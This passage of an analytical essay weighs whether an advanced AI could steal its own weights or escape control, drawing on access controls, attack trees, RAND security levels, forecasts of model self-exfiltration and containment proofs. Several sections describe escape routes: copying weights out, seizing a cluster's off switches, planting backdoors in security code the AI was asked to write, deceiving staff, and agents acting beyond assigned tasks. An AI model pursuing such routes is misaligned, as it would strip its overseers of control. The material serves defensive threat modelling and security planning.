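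The prediction about persuasion depends on the words "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others lost at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so this does not show whether a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

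Researchers have since tested AI systems on both tasks, but it is not entirely clear what results would refute the predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as limited patience. In security, patience may be all an attacker needs. An employee who approves a malicious request usually thinks she is doing her job, not acting against her own interests. The prediction about persuasion could therefore be true even if models became very good at deceiving employees.

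### The controls they would use

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that engineers already use on other systems, rather than having a person approve every action an AI takes. Requiring approval every time would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. A coding assistant, for example, could access the files it was working on but not the model weights. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something breaks, for example by closing the outgoing connection if the monitoring software stops. A circuit breaker halts operations when a measure, such as the amount of data leaving the building, passes a set limit. Auditors assess the system before release and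 at intervals afterwards, and designers make its actions reversible where they can.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. They argue that many limits on a system's power are external to it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

That is true of a missing network cable but less clearly true of a file permission, because a program enforces the permission and programs have flaws. A system that is good enough at finding flaws can use that capability to gain access it wasn't given, and its owners then no longer decide alone how much power it has. Withholding access also restrains a system only if it stays within the access it has been given, and OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* concedes that agents acted beyond their assigned tasks in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

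### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Apart from the question of access, some sceptics argue that certain tasks leave little room for greater intelligence to help. Tic-tac-toe leaves little room because perfect play is easy, but other tasks do so because they are too hard for anyone, however intelligent. Heninger (2023) works out an example of such a hard task in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*.

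He simplifies the game to three round disks of radius *R* at the corners of a triangle, with a gap of at least *L* between any two. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player wants to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance *db* apart. Here *b* is the distance by which a ball's line of travel misses the disk's centre, and *θ* is the angle between that line and the surface's perpendicular where the ball hits, so *b* = *R* sin *θ*. Because the disk is curved, the balls strike it at angles that differ by *dθ*, where *db* = *R* cos *θ* *dθ*. Each ball leaves at the angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now diverge by 2*dθ*. When they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least 2*L* *dθ* apart. The new separation is therefore

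*db*₁ ≥ 2*L* *db*₀ / (*R* cos *θ*) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) *db*₀.

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, has become at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it.

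Nobody can position a ball more precisely than that and still predict its path, because quantum mechanics would make its velocity less certain. Even above that limit, better instruments help little. A player who could locate the ball ten thousand times more precisely than a rival could predict fewer than six additional bounces.

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties in it grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Heninger writes in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that beyond about ten days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess from historical averages. He thinks some human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason.

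AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to manipulation. A manipulator might simulate a person's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the real person the one that works. But where brain activity is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. The manipulator would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave. This is a good argument against that one method, but con artists already manipulate people successfully with rules of thumb.

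### Long plans and short tasks

Barak and Edelman use a similar idea to argue that AI will gain little from superior long-range strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. The further ahead either firm plans, the more its results depend on events nobody can foresee, until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated analysis. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human one, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

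They argue that people would lose control to AI only if powerful systems with long-term goals were much more useful, in several key fields, than systems with only short-term goals. Otherwise people could use the short-term systems to defend themselves.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6, yet those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information well were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

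The Swedish scores are weak evidence that power depends on access rather than intelligence. In a discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that if companies also select executives for charisma or luck, the executives' average intelligence will be lower than if companies selected for intelligence alone, even if more intelligence would help every one of them. We can also infer little from differences among humans about a system far outside the human range.

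Another commenter there, Vanessa Kosoy, objected to the use of chaos theory. She wrote that its standard results apply to systems that stay within fixed bounds, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing. Barak replied that the growth is the predictable part, which a simple rule captures well, and that the rest is noise. That answers her objection if the task is to forecast growth, but not if it is to acquire resources, since someone who is better at building things can end up with more resources without forecasting anything.

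Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, a break-in is mostly a different kind of task. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking. In the same discussion, Barak called hacking fairly well specified, because people catalogue and score security flaws and can check whether an attack on one works. By their own account, then, stealing a file is the sort of short task where extra skill helps. But they also hope AI tools will let people write far more software that is provably secure.

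### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks more generally how much being smarter helps. A project may be limited by something other than intelligence, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five such limits, and the right-hand column below applies each to the theft of weights.

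| Limit | Amodei's example | For a system stealing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Copying a very large file takes time, but computers respond much faster than cells |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more results from accelerators | The system may not know how the defenders monitor it |
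| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | Little effect, since engineers build computers to behave predictably |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements slow down clinical trials | Little effect on a system that ignores rules, unless people enforce them |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No data leaves a machine that has no way of sending a signal |

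Amodei made the list to estimate how quickly AI could do good, for example by curing diseases. He warns that the human constraints bind only an AI that respects them. He also assumes that his "powerful AI" has internet access and every other means of acting available to a remote worker, which is the access that Narayanan and Kapoor want to withhold.

People disagree about how firm these limits are. Amodei expects that intelligence "increasingly routes around" them over time, though never around physical laws. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) treats human imperfections and legal constraints as more binding than he does. A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* instead asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided once AI has done many times more intellectual work than our civilisation has spent on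 any topic.

### Three replies

Heninger describes how good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, instead of trying to predict the bounces. Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* say AI can likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. This reply defeats the idea that chaos protects people in general, and it is especially strong for attacks on computers, because computers do the same thing every time unless something goes wrong.

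Defenders can still use unpredictability. One commenter observes that it is hard to steer someone who bases decisions on random numbers you can't influence. A security team could use such numbers to time its inspections.

A second reply is that an AI may need only a small advantage. AI Impacts makes this reply to Barak and Edelman, whose argument suggests that AI's edge in strategy is smaller than we might think, but not that it is close to zero. The value of a small edge depends on how often the system can try. Suppose its chance of success rises from 1 to 2 per cent per attempt. Over a hundred independent attempts, that raises its chance of succeeding at least once from 63 to 87 per cent. If defenders notice the first failure and shut the system down, the same improvement adds only one percentage point. So the reply holds where the system can easily make many attempts and its failures go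 unnoticed, but it is much weaker where defenders respond quickly.

Aguirre makes the most damaging reply, which is that competition will push owners to grant access. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with examples from other industries. Steamboat and meatpacking companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

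They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is harder to trace a social harm to a particular product than to see whose car crashed. An AI system with too many permissions looks more like social media than like a car, because it may do no visible harm for months, and if someone steals its weights, much of the damage may fall on people other than its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis excludes military AI, where competition may be fiercest.

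They also acknowledge that the pressure exists. They call letting AI do whole jobs from end to end "an ever-present temptation", and they argue against having a person approve every action because less safe competitors would win. They expect owners to hold back because poorly controlled AI makes errors. But owners have little reason to hold back when a system makes few errors, and under the rule that trust follows performance, a more capable system will earn more access. The objection based on competition therefore still holds. It doesn't show that owners will give up every control, but it does mean that nobody should assume they will keep the ones that cost them money.

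### What the position needs to be true

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is reassuring about a particular file of weights only if the people responsible for the file actually withhold access. Every system that could reach it must lack either permission to copy it or the means to send it out, even when a hurried engineer grants a temporary exception. The controls also have to hold against the system they restrict. Each additional organisation that holds a copy of the weights has to meet the same conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available so that no one company or government controls it.

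The argument from ceilings has to hold for the tasks an intruder performs, such as finding flaws in software, avoiding detection and deceiving staff, because a ceiling on how well an AI can forecast elections or run a company would not protect a server.

A planner might need only one of the two conditions. If no system could become much better than the best human hackers, controls that keep out human intruders would also work against AI, even if they were imperfect. If the machine holding the weights had no way to send them anywhere, the system's hacking skill would matter much less. But none of the arguments from Heninger, Barak and Edelman, or Amodei implies that the ability to find software flaws tops out near human level, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to pass that level. A planner would therefore have to rely mostly on the access controls.

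## The case for specifying the attacker, the asset and the route

How well an access control works depends on who is trying to get past it. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) complained about companies that advertised "hacker proof software" and argued that "security" has no meaning without answers to questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

Many security engineers and risk modellers would ask the same questions of anyone who says that a system smarter than any human will steal its weights. They can't check the claim or choose a safeguard until somebody turns it into a threat model. They can do this without first deciding whether Yudkowsky and Soares or Narayanan and Kapoor are right about future AI. The model includes the attacker's ability and the attacker's access as separate entries, so the modeller can see how much each one changes the result.

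### What a threat model has to specify

Take again the coding assistant that might copy its own weights. Its developer needs to settle seven things:

1. Asset: what the attacker wants. The weights fill terabytes, so they are slow to move, whereas the key idea behind a training method might fit in a short message.
2. Attacker: who wants it. The model itself, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence agency differ in skill, money and patience.
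3. Access: what the attacker starts with. The assistant already has an account inside the company, and the gang has to get one.
4. Routes: the ways of getting from that access to the asset.
5. Safeguards: what blocks each route, and whether it depends on people, software or hardware.
6. Detection: who would notice an attempt, how soon, and what they could still do about it.
7. Consequence: what the attacker could do with the asset.

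Changing any one entry can reverse the conclusion. If the attacker is a disgruntled engineer instead of the assistant, the theft may not require a software flaw. If an alarm reaches a guard in a minute instead of taking a month to reach anyone, a slow method of copying stops working, however clever it is.

### Attack trees and attack stages

Schneier proposed attack trees as a methodical way of finding and comparing routes. In his definition, quoted in the textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014), the attacker's goal is the root of the tree and the different ways of achieving it are the leaves. Amenaza's *A Step by Step Guide to Attack Tree-based Risk Analysis* distinguishes OR nodes, where the attacker needs only one of the branches below, from AND nodes, where the attacker needs all of them.

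This small tree shows how an outside thief could steal the weights, with imaginary prices. The thief needs to complete only one of the three rows (OR), but must complete every step in that row (AND).

| Route | Steps | Total cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Find a flaw in the storage software ($200,000) and evade the monitoring ($100,000) | $300,000 |
| Employee | Bribe an engineer ($150,000) and get a disk past the guards ($50,000) | $200,000 |
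| Partner | Break into another company that holds a copy ($120,000) | $120,000 |

Costs add up at an AND node, and at an OR node a sensible thief takes the cheapest branch, so these weights cost $120,000 to steal. If the developer made the storage software ten times harder to break, the figure would not change, because the thief would still take the cheaper route.

The prices also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that costs based on hiring other people may be wrong for a skilled intruder, for whom hours might be a better measure. It recommends modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic. If the attacker is the coding assistant, finding a flaw may take it almost no effort, but it has no cash for a bribe and no hands to carry a disk, so greater intelligence makes some branches much easier and hardly affects others.

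The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) found more than 30 methods based on diagrams of this general kind. A basic attack tree doesn't show the order of events, so engineers also use models of an attack's stages, such as the cyber kill chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin popularised. ATT&CK, from the nonprofit MITRE, catalogues attackers' tactics (what they want at each stage, such as a first foothold in the network) and the techniques they use to get it. Stage models are especially helpful for planning detection, because defenders who catch an intruder at one stage may prevent all the later ones.

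### When one ability drives every step

To estimate the chance that a route succeeds, a modeller estimates the chance of each step and multiplies them together. Suppose the assistant has to find the file, gain permission to read it, send it out and avoid setting off an alarm, each with a probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent.

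But we may have chosen 0.5 because we don't know how capable the assistant is. Perhaps it is equally likely to be good at everything, with a 0.9 chance at each step, or poor at everything, with a 0.1 chance. Each step still averages 0.5. The chance of completing the chain is now

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = ½ × 0.6561 + ½ × 0.0001 ≈ 0.33.

That is more than five times the first answer, although every step looks the same on its own. General capability belongs in a threat model in this way, as the assumption that the same ability helps with every step, so an attacker who manages one will probably manage the next, even if no single step is certain.

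Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier successes into account. An assistant that has found the file is probably the good kind, so its chance of success at the second step is 0.82. Its chances at the third and fourth are about 0.89 and 0.90, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 comes to 0.33 again. A security team that sees an intruder get past the first barrier should therefore worry more about the rest.

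Repeated attempts affect the two cases differently. Ten independent tries, each with a 0.0625 chance of success, give about a 0.48 chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9375¹⁰). With the assistant of unknown ability, ten tries raise the chance from 0.33 to only about 0.50, because success depends almost entirely on whether the assistant is good. Both figures assume that nobody responds to the failures.

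A safeguard that works equally well against clever and stupid attackers makes general ability matter less. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the machine has any usable outgoing connection, however skilled the assistant is, and the other three steps are unchanged. The chance of completing the chain falls from 33 per cent to under 4 per cent. So the argument from general intelligence is strongest against a series of safeguards that all test the same skill.

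### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, applies this approach to one asset, the weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories and looked for a real case of each. The vectors range from outdated software, stolen passwords and less secure copies of the weights to bribery, planting a candidate in a job and military takeover.

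RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", which combines money, people, time, infrastructure and existing access. Each class has a matching security level (SL), defined by the attacks it should be able to stop. The resources below come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which builds on RAND's scheme.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources | Level needed | Independent security layers RAND asks for |
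|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000, several days | SL1 | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000, several weeks | SL2 | Not specified |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals | SL3 | 2 |
| 4 | State group on a standard operation | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | SL4 | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | SL5 | 8 |

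For each vector and class of attacker, the experts scored a single operation's chance of success from 1 to 5. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three lower classes but higher for at least one of the top two, so only a company that plans for states needs to include them. The scores assume an average technology company with basic security, so they don't measure the risk at any particular AI developer.

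The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

The word "independent" in the last column matters a great deal. If each layer stops the attacker half the time, eight independent layers let through one attempt in 256. If the attacker is equally likely to be good or poor at all eight, as in the example above, they let through about one in five. Eight layers of similar software, checked by the same team, could be much closer to the second case.

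### Extending the scheme to other assets and to the model itself

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into a draft list of requirements. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft starts with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and vetted staff. It extends the list of assets beyond weights to research, software, and the data going into and coming out of models. It aims to protect the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their secrecy, so sabotage counts as a failure even if nothing is stolen.

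The design puts the weights in enclosures inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed code runs there, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". The draft's overview gives no general figure for the limit, but at one megabit per second, for example, a five-terabyte file would take about 463 days to send.

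Thiergart and colleagues include a misaligned AI among the attackers, as a distinct insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They say that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against such a system, but their first version contains no measures specific to it. Anyone who uses the draft to answer Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore relying on the overlap. That seems reasonable for the enclosure and the data limit, but vetting staff does much less to protect against an AI that the staff installed themselves.

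The limit on outgoing data does not protect a secret that fits in ten kilobytes, which would pass through the same connection in less than a tenth of a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to such secrets, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and lists 44 attack vectors. The experts consulted for the paper rated routes through people and careless procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. For example, an employee can accidentally give away a technique in conversation.

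The main defence therefore shifts from guarding one place to making sure that few people know the whole of any secret. An organisation might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that their scheme describes only what it would take to protect a given secret against a given class of attacker. They leave others to judge which secrets are worth protecting.

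### Where the probabilities come from

RAND's scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and they don't combine into the probability of a theft. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempt full calculations for nine kinds of attack by people using AI. They estimate harm from four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

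The researchers estimate the chance of success from a chain of steps based on ATT&CK. For each kind of attack, they first estimate the four quantities without AI, using past cases and threat intelligence. They then ask how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. Each expert gives a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of random values from the ranges to produce a distribution for the total.

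Under the formula, AI can raise risk considerably without being brilliant. If it doubles the number of attackers, doubles their attempts and raises the success rate from 5 to 6 per cent, expected harm rises to 4.8 times its previous level. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI available at the time increased total risk, and no single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the models.

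These results are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind of attack, in two rounds separated by a discussion. For wider coverage, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the humans', and the gap in predicted risk grew as the tests got harder. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy for the very capable systems that matter most here. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that experts can find out precisely where they disagree.

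*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this work. In such a network, nodes represent uncertain quantities and arrows show which quantities influence others. The assistant stealing its weights is a simple case, with one node for its general ability and an arrow from that node to each of the four steps. When someone enters new evidence at one node, the program recalculates the probabilities at the others, just as finding the file raised the chance of success at the second step from 0.5 to 0.82.

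A network can also combine expert opinion with data. We treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, and use a larger number when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert estimates that a kind of attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and we give that estimate the weight of ten attempts, two of them successful. If we then observe 20 real attempts and ten succeed, the combined estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent.

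Jackson and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties. Practical networks often treat each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Reports from security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. And no one has the data on intolerable outcomes needed to check whether a network's answers are right. They suggest indirect checks, such as whether a model given the earlier data would have predicted later incidents. This test is demanding, but it is sensible to apply it before using such a network to approve a system.

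### Putting odds on a model's escape

Dean's forecast tries to estimate the specific outcome that interests us. He wrote it to accompany AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI research becomes largely automated during 2027. The figures below are his estimates of the chance that, in December 2027, a company's best model would succeed at each of three things it might attempt.

| Outcome | Leading US company | Leading Chinese company |
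|---|---|---|
| The model runs unmonitored work, and people can't stop it without shutting the computers down | 80% | 50% |
| The model controls a whole cluster, including its off switches | 50% | 20% |
| The model copies itself to storage outside the intended buildings | 30% | 10% |

The same model has three different probabilities of success because the outcomes require different things. By then the American model is far better at hacking than any human team, but Dean still thinks it would probably fail to get a copy out. The figures assume the model tries, so the overall risk of each outcome is its figure multiplied by the chance that the model tries.

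Dean started with a poll of ten people at a security workshop. They estimated how good at hacking an AI doing research in an SL4 data centre would have to be before it could escape. Their combined answer was that it would have to manage a task that would take a top team about 303 days, which implied an even chance that the Chinese model would escape by the end of 2027. Dean cut this to 10 per cent because he expected SL5 by then. He didn't go lower because an AI inside the data centre might notice security mistakes, or put backdoors into security code that people had asked it to write. If it writes most of that code, the safeguards are no longer independent of the attacker.

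Ten answers are a very small sample, and the reduction from 50 to 10 per cent is a judgement unsupported by data. The timing rests on an even larger assumption. In the forecast, the length of hacking task that the leading US model can manage rises from 400 hours in August 2027 to 200,000 in December, a factor of 500 in four months. Dean gets this result by assuming that hacking ability improves along with the ability to speed up AI research. A reader who rejects that assumption can replace it and see how the 30 per cent changes, which is impossible with the bare claim that a superintelligence will escape.

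### Testing extinction scenario by scenario

RAND researchers took the same approach to a much larger claim in their 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Instead of asking whether AI might kill everyone, they examined three ways in which it might: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, presented the work to a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

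The result differed by route. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes and pandemics a bigger threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. These conditions resemble the premises about disposition and access in the argument about stolen weights.

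The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would have many other options once people had lost control. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. It would also be in no hurry, since it might have billions of years.

The objection is right that three scenarios can't add up to the total risk. Evidence that some people would survive a nuclear war doesn't show that they would also survive a ruler who hunted them afterwards. But the Observatory's scenarios begin after the AI has taken control, and taking control also requires an attacker, a starting point and a route. So the RAND study gives useful evidence about its three routes, and the main question about the others is how the AI would gain control.

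### Routes that nobody has listed

The same problem affects every threat model, as Schneier admits in the *Attack Trees* chapter of *Secrets and Lies*. People list threats until they can't think of any more, and then an attacker thinks of another. His favourite example is a gang of Californian art thieves who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. A more capable attacker will presumably find more such routes. If Yudkowsky is right about cognitive uncontainability, defenders might not even recognise some of them in advance.

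One reply is to add the missing routes to the model as a branch labelled "some other way". RAND assumes there are attack vectors unknown to security experts, although it puts no number on them. Suppose the listed routes have a combined chance of 5 per cent and the unlisted ones 10 per cent. The total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 per cent, and halving the risk from the listed routes only reduces it to about 12 per cent. A planner who believed these figures would spend less on defending particular routes and more on measures that help whatever the route, such as faster detection and fewer copies of the file.

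The weakness of this reply is that somebody has to choose the 10 per cent. A person who expects a vastly superior attacker can choose 95, and then the model's result merely reflects that opinion. Even so, two people who agree about every listed route can use the model to see that they differ only over the last branch.

Red-teaming, in which a company hires people to attack it, gives some evidence about that branch. For SL3, RAND asks for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. For SL4, it also asks for repeated attempts to get the weights out. If such teams keep getting in by routes nobody had listed, the remainder should be large. It can be smaller once they stop finding new routes, but only for attackers of roughly their own ability.

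RAND also allows for surprise when it defines attackers by their resources instead of their methods. At SL3, it tells defenders to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or capabilities. Class 5 includes people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and nobody has to specify what they would do with it. This works fairly well for states, which have surprised defenders many times and left some record of it.

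However, an AI fits RAND's scale badly, because each class on it has all the capacities of the classes below. A model inside a data centre might find software flaws as well as the best state agency but have no way to bribe a guard. Dean expresses AI skill as a number of people, and rates the leading model of August 2027 as equal to 250 top hackers on tasks that take a working day. In Grace's example of the mathematicians, no number of people who can solve a problem of difficulty 9 will solve one of difficulty 10, so a headcount accounts for more labour but not necessarily for better ideas.

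A better way to protect against unknown routes is to defend a step they all share. However the attacker reaches the weights, a very large amount of data has to leave the enclosure, so the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data is more useful than a defence against any one method of entry. The limit doesn't cover encrypted disks carried by people, which the draft requires for larger transfers. It also protects the weights only if the device that enforces it does exactly what its designers intended.

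## The case for relying on mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can show that such a device follows its specification whatever an attacker sends it. If the proof is correct and describes the real device, it holds however intelligent the attacker is, because nobody can do what is mathematically impossible. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's warning that defenders can't list a smarter attacker's options has reason to favor proof, since it covers every option within its assumptions.

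Others use mathematics to argue the opposite, that nobody can contain a superintelligent system. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2021 journal article by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, starts from one of the oldest results in computer science.

### From the halting problem to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists. If someone had written one, we could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "it finishes" and finishing if the answer is "it runs forever". The procedure would then be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

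Alfonseca and colleagues get from this to harm in five steps:

1. They define a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which answers whether a program *R* will harm humans when it runs on input *D*. For a superintelligent system, *D* is the state of the world.
2. They define containment as a function Control(*R*, *D*), which stops *R* if Harm answers yes and lets it run otherwise.
3. They construct a program called HaltHarm. It runs any program *T* on any input *I* in isolation, where *T* can hurt nobody. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms humans.
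4. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* finishes. Anyone who had the function Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and solve the halting problem, so no procedure for Harm works for every program.
5. They assume that a superintelligent program can run anything a computer can run and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem.

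The first four steps are sound, but they show only that no single procedure works for all programs. We may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe. For example, the paper's own list of undecidable problems includes whether a program accepts exactly one password. No procedure can decide this for every program, but a programmer can write one line that compares the user's input with a stored string, and anyone who reads the line can see that it accepts only that string.

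The paper also uses the "busy beaver" problem to show how hard prediction is in practice. The task is to find which very simple machine with a given number of states writes the most symbols before it stops. For five states, the paper reports about 40 machines that nobody had been able to classify. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is undecidable.

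Developers also choose which programs to run. They can use a cautious checker that returns either "proved safe" or "not proved", and run only the programs it proves safe. The checker will reject many harmless programs, but it never has to approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that any practical method must accept some small rate of error, and with such a checker, developers can limit those errors to rejecting harmless programs.

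A developer can protect a file of weights without predicting what the AI will do. The developer only needs to know that the device on the wire limits how much data can leave. The paper's definition of containment is much more demanding, because Control has to stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it would not. A sealed box easily meets the requirement to prevent harm.

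Formal verification means proving that a program has some desired property. The paper objects that this works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would be useful precisely because it could take in the whole state of the world. This is a strong objection to trying to prove that a general-purpose AI will never hurt anyone, but it has little force against a proof about the much simpler device that limits the AI's connection.

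### Does every security system fail?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, make a broader claim, which they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security: every security system will eventually fail. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.)

Despite its name, the claim is an induction from a list of past failures, including forged signatures, picked locks, prison escapes, bribed police officers and broken cryptographic protocols. Since the list contains only failures, it doesn't show how many safeguards worked until somebody retired them. The paper adds that if your system has not failed, you should "just wait longer", so no observation could count against the claim.

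The claim that every safeguard eventually fails becomes a theorem if we assume that a safeguard that has lasted so far has the same probability *p* of failing in each further year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows, however small *p* is. But the time to failure depends on *p*. If *p* is 10 per cent, the safeguard has an even chance of lasting about six and a half years, and if *p* is 0.01 per cent, about 6,900 years. The assumption may also be false. If *p* starts at 10 per cent and halves every year because engineers keep fixing flaws, the chance that the safeguard never fails is about 81 per cent.

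A developer whose weights will be obsolete in five years needs an estimate of *p*, and the thesis doesn't provide one. The thesis is still reasonable evidence that *p* is not tiny for large systems that depend on unverified software and on people, which describes most systems in use.

Yampolskiy's argument about the stakes is better. Ordinary cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but he thinks a single failure of a superintelligent system might be an unrecoverable catastrophe. If so, we should demand a very low *p*, and proof is one of the few ways to get one.

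### The energy needed to guess a key

Ciphers are the best-known safeguard that limits attackers by their resources. A cipher scrambles a file using a secret number called a key, and only someone with the key can unscramble it. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. An attacker who knows no better method than guessing has to try them one by one.

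Physics sets a minimum price for this. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules.

Suppose, generously, that testing a key requires erasing only one bit. The energy needed per guess is the same however intelligent the attacker is, and testing every key would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use all of its output for nearly 3 × 10²⁰ years, or about 20 billion times the age of the universe.

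The result depends heavily on key length. For a 128-bit key, the minimum energy is only about 10¹⁶ joules, which a large nuclear reactor generates in about four months. Real computers need vastly more than the minimum, but the obstacle for the shorter key is engineering rather than the limit on the Sun's energy.

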